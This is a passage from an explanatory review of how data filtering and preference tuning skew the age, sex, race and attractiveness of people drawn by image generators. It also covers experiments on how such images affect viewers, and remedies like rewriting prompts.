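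Hong and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a similar web dataset, and kept the 30% with the highest similarity. They used Amazon's Rekognition to estimate sex and age in about 11,000 images with a single face. There were 42% more male than female faces before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Among people under 20, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men, and passed the filter more often. Above 20 the pattern reversed, and older women passed substantially less often than older men. The filter therefore strengthened an existing skew towards young women and older men. The older people in Midjourney's images are also mostly men, though filtering is only one possible cause.

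Black faces passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces, which does not fit a simple preference for White faces. Hong and colleagues assigned race by comparing each face's CLIP vector with those of portraits in the Chicago Face Database. The filter also relied on CLIP, so the ranking might change if an independent classifier assigned race.

Geography had a clearer effect. Websites from non-Western countries generally had the lowest pass rates. Most of this gap probably comes from language, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Pairs with English text passed 48% of the time, and among them the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and did not always appear. This smaller gap is the one that matters for a generator trained only on English captions. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any website type, which probably increased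 the share of professional models among the faces.

Hong and colleagues warn that these differences do not prove that CLIP reacts to the people in the pictures. A shop that writes careful descriptions for search engines will get more of its images through the filter, whoever appears in them. The images of older women are missing from the training set whatever the reason, but if poor descriptions are the cause, better captions could save many of them.

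None of these audits compared generators trained with and without the filter, so it is unknown how much either filter changes the people a generator draws. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) shows that such a comparison is feasible. It compares a model trained on 1.18 billion images with another trained on the 43% of them that passed an extra filter, whose criteria included brightness and the shape of the image. The filtered model did worse on three of four benchmarks and scored 0.12 for rendering text, compared with 0.52 for the unfiltered model, so the developers dropped the filter. The report does not give the ages or origins of the people either model drew.

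## How does training on human preferences change the faces?

After a generator has learned from filtered pictures, many developers train it again on people's choices between generated pictures. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of the 18 open-weight models on the text-to-image leaderboard of LMArena, a site where visitors compare models. Developers had tuned ten of the models on human preferences but not three others, and the documentation for the remaining five was unclear. If the people choosing like young, attractive faces, the generator may learn to draw more of them, even when nobody was asked to judge looks.

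### How choices become scores

Pick-a-Pic, a widely used collection of preferences, came from a web app where visitors typed a prompt, saw two images and clicked on the one they preferred. A reward model turns many such choices into a score $r$ for any image. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer image $A$ to image $B$ is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

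Training raises the score of the chosen image and lowers the score of the other, until the predicted probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0.5 represents a mild preference, where people would choose the higher-scoring image 62% of the time.

Most reward models also receive the prompt, so they can learn that people like pictures that match their request. But the training data doesn't record why someone picked an image. If people tend to pick the image with the better-looking person, such images will get higher scores, whether people chose them for the face, the lighting or the match to the prompt.

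### How scores change the pictures

In fine-tuning, a developer adjusts the generator to raise the average score of its images, minus a penalty that grows as the generator departs from its original behaviour. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the ideal result for a prompt $c$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{old}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big).$$

Tuning multiplies each image's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(c)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, is small, high-scoring images dominate and variety falls.

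Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of the people a generator draws are old, and that the reward model scores every old face 0.5 lower than every young one. If $\beta$ is 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of an old face by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and the share of old people becomes

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.37}{0.3\times 0.37+0.7}\approx 14\%.$$

A preference that raters follow in only 62 of 100 choices has more than halved the share of old people. That share would be 21% with $\beta$ at 1 and 0.3% with $\beta$ at 0.1.

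Some developers tune in rounds and measure the penalty from the latest version of the generator instead of the original. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect can then accumulate. In the example, a second round at the same strength would reduce the share of old people to 5.5%, and a third would reduce it to 2.1%.

The rule also applies within a group. If a smooth-skinned woman of 75 scores higher than a wrinkled one, tuning will make the model give 75-year-olds in general smoother skin. This could be one reason users who ask for an old person get a beautified one, but nobody seems to have tested it.

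Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images, which is called direct preference optimisation. The derivation in *FestDPO* (2026) shows that both methods have the same ideal result if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but real training only approximates that result.

A reward model can also steer a generator without changing it, through the random noise from which a picture starts. If $G(\varepsilon,p)$ is the picture that the generator makes from noise $\varepsilon$ and prompt $p$, the ReNO method repeatedly nudges the noise in the direction that raises the score:

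$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\big[K(\varepsilon_t)+\lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t,p),p)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward $R$, and $K$ keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise. The exponential rule describes fine-tuning with a penalty, which makes high-scoring pictures more common. It does not apply to ReNO, which raises the score of a single picture over as many steps as the user allows.

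### Do people choose the better-looking face?

To test this, Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked.

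The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws in generated images could not affect it. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when asked about aesthetics (p = 0.0006) and when asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018), though the tendency was weaker for fidelity (p = 0.028 for the difference). Trustworthy-looking faces also ranked somewhat higher, but familiar ones did not.

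Even among real photographs, those of the more attractive celebrities may have been taken by better photographers, in which case participants asked about quality would have been right to rank those photographs higher. None of the photographs was labelled as blurry in the collection, but that label does not cover lighting or composition. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so a high rank may have influenced the rating.

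The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. LMArena ranks generators with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. The simulation matched the less attractive photographs against the more attractive generated faces, and each group started with 1,500 points. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished with 1,562 points on average and the photographs with 1,438, so a generated face would win about 67% of the time. When the researchers instead matched the more attractive photographs against the less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only 12 points.

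The second lead is smaller partly because the two sides' attractiveness ratings were closer, differing by 10 points out of 100 compared with 34 in the first set-up. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a weakness in leaderboards, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard. Visitors to a real leaderboard also compare landscapes, logos and lettering, where faces make no difference.

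### The same preference in reward models

If people favour attractive faces, models trained on their choices should favour them too. The team used editing software to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time in 100 CelebA-HQ portraits, covering the collection's 40 labels, such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive". They then scored the 16,000 edited images with five models trained on human preferences. The table shows how strongly the score rose or fell with the strength of the edit.

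| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Next strongest (or stronger) attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58), oval face (0.49) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56), oval face (0.55) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47), chubby (−0.45) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49), chubby (−0.46) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39), necklace (−0.34) |

"Attractive" ranked first for four of the five models, though for MPS it was nearly tied with "pointy nose". PickScore, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the Pick-a-Pic preference data, also gave much higher scores to younger faces. When the software added lipstick, CLIP's scores fell (−0.31) while PickScore's rose (0.51), and the preference data are the most likely cause of that difference.

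The researchers acknowledge that an edit meant to make a face more attractive may also make it younger or change the picture's quality, so they also tested HPSv3, the only one of the five whose training included real photographs, on unedited portraits. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with both people's attractiveness ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 and the "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ. Attractiveness would thus account for only about 12% of the variation in scores, but none of CelebA-HQ's other 39 labels predicted the score nearly as well.

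ImageReward was the least affected. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each face, ImageReward's preference for attractive faces disappeared, while the other four models' preferences mostly shrank but remained. ImageReward's raters judged how well each image matched the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the images, whereas Pick-a-Pic told people to click on the image they personally preferred. This pattern is consistent with the effect of wording in the user study, though the datasets also differ in their images and raters.

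### Younger, prettier and more often female

Mannering and colleagues next fine-tuned two generators with these scores, using HPSv2.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore for a small generator that draws only celebrity-style faces. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 images and estimated attractiveness with a model trained on people's ratings. The estimates rose for both generators.

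For the small generator, they also compared 1,000 faces made from the same starting noise before and after tuning. According to a classifier, many faces had become younger or changed from male to female, and non-White faces had often become White. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduces another tuning method, similarly warns that training on Pick-a-Pic may produce "overly feminized" people when the prompt doesn't specify sex.

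Optimising the noise could even override the prompt. The team asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 for 20 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average attractiveness of the generated faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 received the same prompt, so it should have favoured unattractive faces, but its score for PixArt-α's images rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces became more attractive.

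In a longer run on 300 PixArt-α images, with prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age band became younger, and the 16 to 24 band grew the most. The classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this run provides no evidence about race.

### Correcting the score

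The same team tried to remove attractiveness from the scores after training. Their corrected score is $\hat S=S+aA+b$, where $S$ is the original score and $A$ the estimated attractiveness of the face. They choose $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2+\lambda\, I(A;\hat S).$$

The first term keeps the corrected score close to the original. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing attractiveness does not help predict the corrected score.

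They generated 10,000 images with each of five generators, using 1,000 from each to set the correction and the other 9,000 to test it. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 pairings of the five generators with four reward models, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

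The correction takes little compute, but Mannering and colleagues did not tune a generator with the corrected scores. Tuning might produce faces that the reward model scores highly and the attractiveness estimator underrates, which would bring back the preference for attractive faces. The formula also ignores the prompt, so it would lower an attractive face's score even when the user had asked for one. If a reward model separately gives young or female faces higher scores, the correction would leave whatever part of that preference does not overlap with attractiveness.

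### Black people who become White

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test whether raising a reward model's score for an image changes the person's apparent race. They needed images of, say, a Black female doctor generated from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. Generators rarely produce such images from that prompt, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would. They made three reference images for each of 120 combinations of race, sex and occupation, then adjusted the noise over 400 steps until the generator's picture resembled the references. Finally, they optimised the noise for 100 more steps to raise the score from a single reward model.

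With ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the images of Black people ended up classified as White. Averaged over Black, Asian and Latino people, the share classified as White was 89% with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Images of White people were nearly always still classified as White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, whereas HPSv2.1 and PickScore mostly turned men into women in the tests by Mannering and colleagues.

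Some of this may be drift. The starting noise came from a long search, and almost any small change to it might return the picture to the generator's White default. Two results suggest that drift is not the whole explanation. When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, people who were not White tended to keep their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the others became Black. CLIP also changed far fewer people than HPS did, but the standard settings give the two scores different weights, so HPS may just have been applied more strongly.

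The classifier is another weak point. Like Hong and colleagues' method, it compares the CLIP vectors of generated images with those of plain studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The generated people stand in kitchens and hospitals, and if a picture becomes brighter or smoother, its vector might move closer to those of the portraits of White people even if the person hardly changes. Human raters could check this by judging a few hundred pairs of images from before and after optimisation.

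The same team found sexualisation with LAION's aesthetic predictor, but it was strongest with PickScore. With prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", PickScore added 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men to the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

### Matched pictures

To test whether reward models score some groups higher than others, Abdel Magid and colleagues used three collections of counterfactual images. The images in each set are meant to be identical except for the person's race or sex. CausalFace contains faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people at work and in other settings. A reward model that measures only picture quality should give the images in a set about equal scores on average.

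HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as one for a "dishonest" person. ImageReward's ranking may be related to its low scores for faces edited to have narrower eyes, although the label for narrow eyes also covers squinting. Another scorer, VQAScore, ranked White people first for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. For occupations, scores tended to be higher for the gender that holds most of those jobs in the U.S.

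The pictures in a set are not perfectly matched, since earrings, facial hair or backgrounds sometimes change too. Average ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, so a group can come last by a tiny margin. CausalFace also varies age, but the researchers analysed only race and sex. The same collection could therefore be used to test whether reward models give older faces lower scores.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) got a different result for race in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They generated pictures with FLUX of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, such as baking and fishing, and scored them against prompts that mentioned only "a person". HPSv2.0 gave slightly higher scores to pictures of Middle Eastern people, HPSv2.1 to those of Latino people and PickScore to those of East Asian people. Both versions of HPS scored pictures of White people a little below average.

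HPS does not score images of White people higher in every set of images. FLUX may give different groups different clothes or backgrounds, which could affect their scores. The counterfactual sets control for this better, though imperfectly, so they deserve somewhat more weight. Neither study shows how these models would rank ordinary photographs of people from different countries.

### The reward model sets the direction

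Cai and colleagues mainly studied video, but text-to-video generators often use reward models trained on still images, so the results are relevant to image generators too. They first examined preference data for pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.0, people usually preferred the image of the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, people usually preferred the image of the woman for 11 of 18 activities, which is close to what chance would produce.

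The team also reports that both datasets favour White people, who account for 43% of the preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But these shares may only reflect how often White people appear in the images. They would be evidence of a preference if White people were more common among the chosen images than among the rejected ones.

The researchers then tuned the same video generator separately with three reward models and had three AI models label the people in the videos. The table shows the published bias scores converted to percentages. The share of men comes from prompts that name an ethnic group, and the share of White people comes from prompts that don't.

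| Reward model used for tuning | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | 69% | 88% |

Two versions of the same reward model had opposite effects. Tuning with HPSv2.0 made the mostly male default even more male, while tuning with HPSv2.1 brought it much closer to an even split, as did tuning with PickScore. HPSv2.1 scored women only slightly higher than men in the test with FLUX's pictures, yet tuning with it cut the share of men by 29 percentage points. The exponential rule allows for this because a small gap in score can have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

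The changes in the share of White people are small enough that chance could explain them. The published scores make the changes look larger because they appear to measure how far a group exceeds an equal share among only the groups that appear. After tuning with HPSv2.0, White people's excess fell from 0.64 to 0.37, mainly because Black and East Asian people, who were already rare, disappeared from the videos. That left two groups instead of four and raised the equal share from 25% to 50%, so the lower score reflects a loss of variety rather than better balance.

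The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from two reward models that the team deliberately trained to prefer one sex. They built 2.94 million pairs of pictures of the same activity and ethnic group, one with a man and one with a woman. They trained one reward model to prefer the man in every pair and the other to prefer the woman. Tuning with the first raised the share of men from 90% to 98%, and tuning with the second lowered it to 65%. Since the reward models differed only in which picture they were trained to prefer, the preferences must have caused the difference.

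Other parts of the training can outweigh a reward model's bias. Training for T2V-Turbo, another video generator, combined HPSv2.1 with two models that score how well a video matches its text. The share of men rose from 88% in the base generator to 92%, although HPSv2.1 alone had lowered it in the other experiment.

Tuning with HPSv2.1 also made the main person's apparent ethnicity more consistent within videos. It stayed the same in every sampled frame of 57% of the videos before tuning and 83% after. This is a technical improvement, but Cai and colleagues point out that a stereotype shown consistently is also harder to recognise as an error.

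### How far do these results apply?

The experiments leave little doubt that preference tuning can change people's apparent age, sex and looks, but how much it has done so in today's products is unknown. The image generators tested are small open models, and most are several years old. The noise-optimisation runs optimised for a single score over 20 to 100 steps. This is probably much stronger optimisation than most products use, since developers often combine several scores and stop before the pictures deteriorate. The evidence for an effect on race comes mainly from the noise-optimisation runs and the small celebrity-face generator.

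The software used to assess the results could also be systematically wrong. The attractiveness estimator matched the labels on 81% of ordinary portraits, but it may not be as accurate on optimised images. A process that smooths skin and adds make-up could cause a classifier to label a man as younger or as a woman, when a human viewer would see the same man with a beauty filter.

Images from newer generators also show a link between attractiveness and reward-model scores, though it is weaker than in the edited portraits. In the images that Mannering and colleagues made to test their correction, attractiveness correlated with the four reward models' scores at 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.2 and 0.17 to 0.31 for Z-Image. Tuning can amplify a weak preference, which is a plausible reason why people rate faces from Midjourney's later releases as more attractive than those from version 6. Midjourney has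 not published the details needed to test this.

However, models can default to young faces without preference tuning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is one of the three models on the leaderboard whose documentation shows no preference tuning, yet 97% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's default faces looked under 40 in Wei and colleagues' test. This default must therefore come mostly from earlier stages of training.

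## What do these images do to the people who see them?

Several teams have tested whether generated images change people's beliefs or decisions by showing the images to one group and comparing its answers with those of a group that saw something else. But they measured the effects in the same session, and none of them tested beliefs about old age.

### A hiring experiment

Alvero and colleagues asked 570 U.S. adults to judge applicants for a job as a "Customer Success Associate". Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which showed how generous each rater was. They then rated 20 more, including 12 real people whose photographs were the same for everyone. For the other eight, one group saw ordinary photographs, one saw retouched versions of those photographs, and one saw AI-generated faces. The written qualifications were the same for all groups.

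The researchers chose the AI faces because earlier raters had found them very attractive. Those faces averaged 5.75 on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary photographs.

| Candidates rated | Measure | Real-photo group | Retouched group | AI-face group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight whose pictures differed | Hireability (1–7) | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.53 |
| | Advanced to interview | 82.5% | 82.7% | 84.8% |
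| | Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.31 | 5.36 |
| The twelve real people everyone saw | Hireability (1–7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| | Advanced to interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| | Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

Participants who had seen the AI faces rejected about one more in every 20 real candidates. They also rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, after adjustment for how generous each rater was. The candidates with AI faces scored slightly higher than those with ordinary photographs on both ratings. Both effects would hurt an applicant with an ordinary photograph whose rivals used generated portraits, although the experiment did not test portraits made to resemble a real applicant.

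The statistical evidence is moderate. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effects, so they used one-sided tests. After correction for testing three outcomes, the p-values were 0.037 for hireability, 0.037 for interviews and 0.011 for trustworthiness. Two-sided tests with the same correction would give about 0.074, 0.074 and 0.021, so only the p-value for trustworthiness would remain below the usual 0.05 threshold.

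It is also unclear which feature of the AI faces mattered. They were more attractive, smoother and more regular than the photographs, and they showed a different mix of ethnic groups. Many participants may also have noticed that the faces were artificial, since separate raters identified these eight faces as AI-generated 79% of the time. But suspicion that the applicants were fake is unlikely to explain the result, because participants trusted the candidates with AI faces slightly more than those with real ones.

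The retouched photographs don't show whether the AI faces had an effect because they were artificial or because they were attractive. The retouching imitated a one-tap filter in a popular photo app and raised the automatic attractiveness score by only about 0.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the result shows only that light retouching has little effect. A fourth group shown real faces as attractive as the AI ones would have separated the two explanations.

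The attractiveness of the AI faces is a plausible cause of the lower ratings. Alvero and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s in which seeing very attractive people lowered ratings of other people's attractiveness. If each AI face made the next face look worse, ratings should have been lowest right after an AI face. They were not, and the effect did not clearly grow as participants saw more AI faces. The results are still consistent with standards that rose quickly and stayed high, because everyone in the group shown AI faces saw two of them before the first of the twelve real candidates.

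The effect of ordinary generated images is probably smaller. Even GPT Image 1.5, the generator people rated highest, averaged only 5.16. The published results combine all twelve real candidates, so they don't show whether older or darker-skinned applicants lost more than others.

### Do viewers take the pictures as evidence?

AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether generated images change what people believe about a group. In four experiments, they showed six images to each participant, all native English speakers in the United States. They asked about the person in each image and then asked for an estimate. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any images.

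| Estimate requested | Stereotyped images | Varied images | Change after stereotyped images | Change after varied images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of U.S. chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | Not significant | Lower |
| Share of U.S. accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher | Lower |
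| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with covered heads | Three with, three without | Higher | Lower |

Telling participants that an AI, rather than an artist, had created the images made no significant difference. Labelling images as AI-generated may therefore do little to stop people from drawing conclusions from them.

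AlDahoul and colleagues plot the answers and mark the significant differences, but they don't give the average change in percentage points. They describe the lower estimates as less biased, but lower estimates can be less accurate. If 80% of dietitians were White and a varied set of images moved people's estimate from 75% to 60%, the images would have made them less accurate. The procedure may also exaggerate the effect, because people can easily guess what the experiment is about when they describe the facial hair of six men and are then asked how many such men have beards.

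In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether seeing Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers changes who people think is likely to be one. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion's images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the first task. Of the Stable Diffusion images, 85% showed White men.

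The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. A fall in the share that went to Asian women accounted for more than half of this increase. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share that went to White men fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A follow-up experiment replicated the result. The photographs and the generated images showed different people, so participants had applied what they saw to strangers. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts.

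Quick, automatic associations seem harder to strengthen. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) had 1,881 people across three studies use what looked like a new image generator. The researchers controlled how many of the four images for prompts such as "physicist" and "nurse" showed women. A sorting task then measured whether participants were faster when words for men shared a key with words for brilliance.

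Stereotyped images did not strengthen the association between brilliance and men, which was already quite strong among participants who had seen only images of objects. Images that reversed the stereotype, with only female physicists and only male nurses, weakened the association. Images split evenly between men and women had no significant effect. Fewer than 5% of participants wanted a generator to reverse the stereotypes, and most preferred either the real proportions or a more even split.

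These results are compatible with the other two experiments. Six pictures can shift a guess about something people rarely think about, such as how many Middle Eastern men have beards, but they can add less to a belief that viewers have absorbed since childhood. In Sim and colleagues' studies, people who used image generators more often also held more sexist views. The images could have contributed to those views, but people who hold them may also be more likely to use generators.

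### Older viewers

Image generators depict people as young by default, so the most useful missing experiment would test how the images affect viewers' judgments about age. Researchers could show viewers six generated images of accountants in their twenties, then ask what share of accountants are over 50 or have the viewers choose between job applicants of different ages.

Some evidence on how older people respond to other stereotypes comes from Sim and colleagues, who found that images reversing the gender stereotype had an especially large effect on older adults. Older participants usually showed a stronger association between men and brilliance, but this pattern reversed among those who had seen the images. Older people's associations can therefore change, at least within a single session. Alvero and colleagues' experiment offers little evidence on this age group because only 38 of its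 570 participants were 65 or older.

For *Perfect faces, imperfect fit* (2026), Sharma and Fatima interviewed Australians aged 65 and over about advertisements made with AI. Most disliked the generated faces. One participant called them "too perfect to trust", and another wanted to see real people in anything about care or pensions. Sharma and Fatima conclude that such images could weaken public campaigns on screening, vaccination and aged care.

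The interviews explain why some older people object to the images, but they don't measure how the images affect a campaign's results. People who say they distrust an advertisement may still book the screening it recommends. The article also doesn't give the number of interviewees, and the participants knew they were discussing AI. One said a friendly, honest face would make the message more believable even if the face was AI-generated.

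Viewers who don't know that a face is AI-generated may react differently. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes an experiment in which 169 people tried to tell real faces from generated ones and were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its headline finding, that people trusted AI faces more than real ones, is the opposite of what the older Australians said. In Alvero and colleagues' experiment, candidates with AI faces were also rated slightly more trustworthy.

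Older people may be more suspicious than younger ones, or people of any age may become suspicious once they know a face is generated. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing older and younger adults the same vaccination leaflet with either a real or a generated face, telling only half of them which kind it was, and counting how many in each group make an appointment.

### Viewers outside the West

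AlDahoul et al. and Alvero et al. recruited participants only in the United States. The beard experiment therefore shows what Americans infer about Middle Eastern men, but it doesn't show how the same six pictures affect a clean-shaven man in Beirut. Local viewers know many more men than the pictures show, so their estimates may hardly change. Being depicted that way could still affect how they feel.

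Most of the recorded reactions from people outside the West come from the focus groups and workshops described earlier. The Ugandan evaluators' complaints are direct evidence that the images offended them, but the fear that the images would deter tourists was a prediction about other viewers.

How real a generated face looks may also depend on its race. Australian National University's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* (2023) describes research in which people judged generated White faces to be real more often than photographs of White people. Generated faces of people of colour had no such advantage. Newer generators may have changed this. If not, a campaign with generated faces would look more convincing when the faces are White, even in a country where few people are White.

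### Effects inferred from older research

Many claims about harm to viewers rest on research into other kinds of images. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* found that four generators showed too many White and normal-weight patients, and that some depicted women with prostate cancer. Its concern that such pictures spread misconceptions about illness is reasonable, but the study did not examine their effect on viewers.

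AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that narrow depictions could lower the self-esteem of the people depicted. They base this on the theory that people judge themselves by comparison with others, but they did not measure self-esteem. Alvero and colleagues cite studies in which social media led young women to compare their looks with other people's and feel worse about their bodies. Attractive generated faces could plausibly have a similar effect.

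This reasoning is harder to extend to older women. A woman of 75 may not compare herself with a flawless 25-year-old, but she might compare herself with a generated 75-year-old who has hardly any wrinkles. If so, making generators show more old people could harm some viewers unless the faces also look their age.

### Will generated images bias the next generators?

A common worry is that generated images will enter later training sets and make each new generator more skewed than the last. A simple model shows when this would happen. Let $r$ be the share of old people in real photographs and $f$ the fraction of each new training set that the previous generator made. Suppose that a generator draws old people at $k$ times their share of its training data. Their share $s$ then changes from one training set to the next according to

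$$s_{n+1}=(1-f)\,r+f\,k\,s_n,$$

and, if $fk$ is below 1, it settles at

$$s^{*}=\frac{(1-f)\,r}{1-fk}.$$

If $k$ is 1, the generator matches its data and the bias doesn't grow. Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ is 20% and $k$ is 0.5. If a generator were trained only on real photographs, 10% of the people it produced would be old. That share would settle at about 8% if 30% of each training set were generated, and at about 2% if 90% were. The bias keeps growing only if developers stop adding real photographs. Otherwise, its size depends on how much generated material they include and how strongly their models exaggerate.

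An image generator can learn from generated images which race and sex to draw by default. AlDahoul and colleagues retrained SDXL on its own images of people in 21 professions, making a separate version for each of 12 combinations of race and sex. The training captions named only the profession, yet each version learned to draw mainly its assigned group, even for professions that were not in the training images. But the researchers trained these versions only on generated images selected for this purpose, whereas a web dataset mixes generated images with real photographs.

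Glickman and Sharot tested whether a bias can pass from people to an AI system and back to people, though they studied judgements of faces rather than generated images. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and answered "sad" 53% of the time when the correct figure was 50%. An image classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of the sets as sad. New participants answered "sad" 50% of the time before seeing the classifier's answers and 61% of the time in the last block of trials.

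The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels it learned from were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with the same 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the bias without exaggerating it. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it called every set of faces sad. If image generators behave similarly, vague or wrong captions could make them exaggerate a bias that they would otherwise only copy.

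## What corrects the bias, and what does each remedy cost?

The easiest remedy is a more specific prompt. Novikov and colleagues' results suggest that a user who asks for a 70-year-old will usually get someone who looks roughly that age, and that naming a nationality produces images of people whom the models otherwise leave out.

General appeals for fairness do much less. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 3, using 100 occupations and 12 images per prompt. They measured balance among $k$ groups with a fairness score,

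$$F=1-\frac{\sum_i |p_i-1/k|}{2(1-1/k)},$$

where $p_i$ is each group's share of the people. The score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. Adding a sentence such as "Please avoid gender bias" raised the score for sex from 0.17 to 0.29. Naming a sex in every prompt, split evenly between men and women, raised it to 0.73.

Specific words in a prompt can affect more than the person they describe. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. Changing the guitarist from "African" to "Asian" also changed the violinist's apparent ethnicity, so a user has to describe each person separately. Naming a nationality tends to bring in national dress, so the prompt should mention clothes too. Even this can fail, as the feathered headgear in pictures of Indigenous people shows.

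No one seems to have tested whether a phrase like "ordinary-looking" makes faces less glamorous. Asking for particular features, such as deep wrinkles, works only sometimes. Better prompts also leave the default unchanged, because a user who is content with a young white doctor has no reason to ask for anyone else.

### Prompts that the product rewrites

A company can automatically add words about race or sex to users' prompts. In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without giving a race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population, and it made users 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. A twelvefold increase could be a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. Some months later,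 Luccioni and colleagues still found DALL-E 2 the least diverse of the three models they studied.

OpenAI did not explain the technique. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes unrequested text in some of the images, which might appear if the product were adding words to prompts.

OpenAI disclosed more about DALL-E 3. In early trials the people in its images were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts for DALL-E 3, to describe more varied people. Its evaluations of the rewriting covered race and gender but not age, even though the early images had also skewed young.

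The omission shows in later results. In *Ethical-Lens*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2024) scored several generators for imbalance, with lower scores for more balanced images. Using GPT-4V, an AI model that interprets pictures, to assess the images, they gave DALL-E 3 scores of 0.33 for gender, 0.50 for race and 0.84 for age. Their own system, which rewrites prompts and edits finished images, reduced SDXL's imbalance from 0.84 to 0.20 for gender, but only from 0.94 to 0.57 for age. It also made the images match users' prompts about 5% less well, as measured by CLIP.

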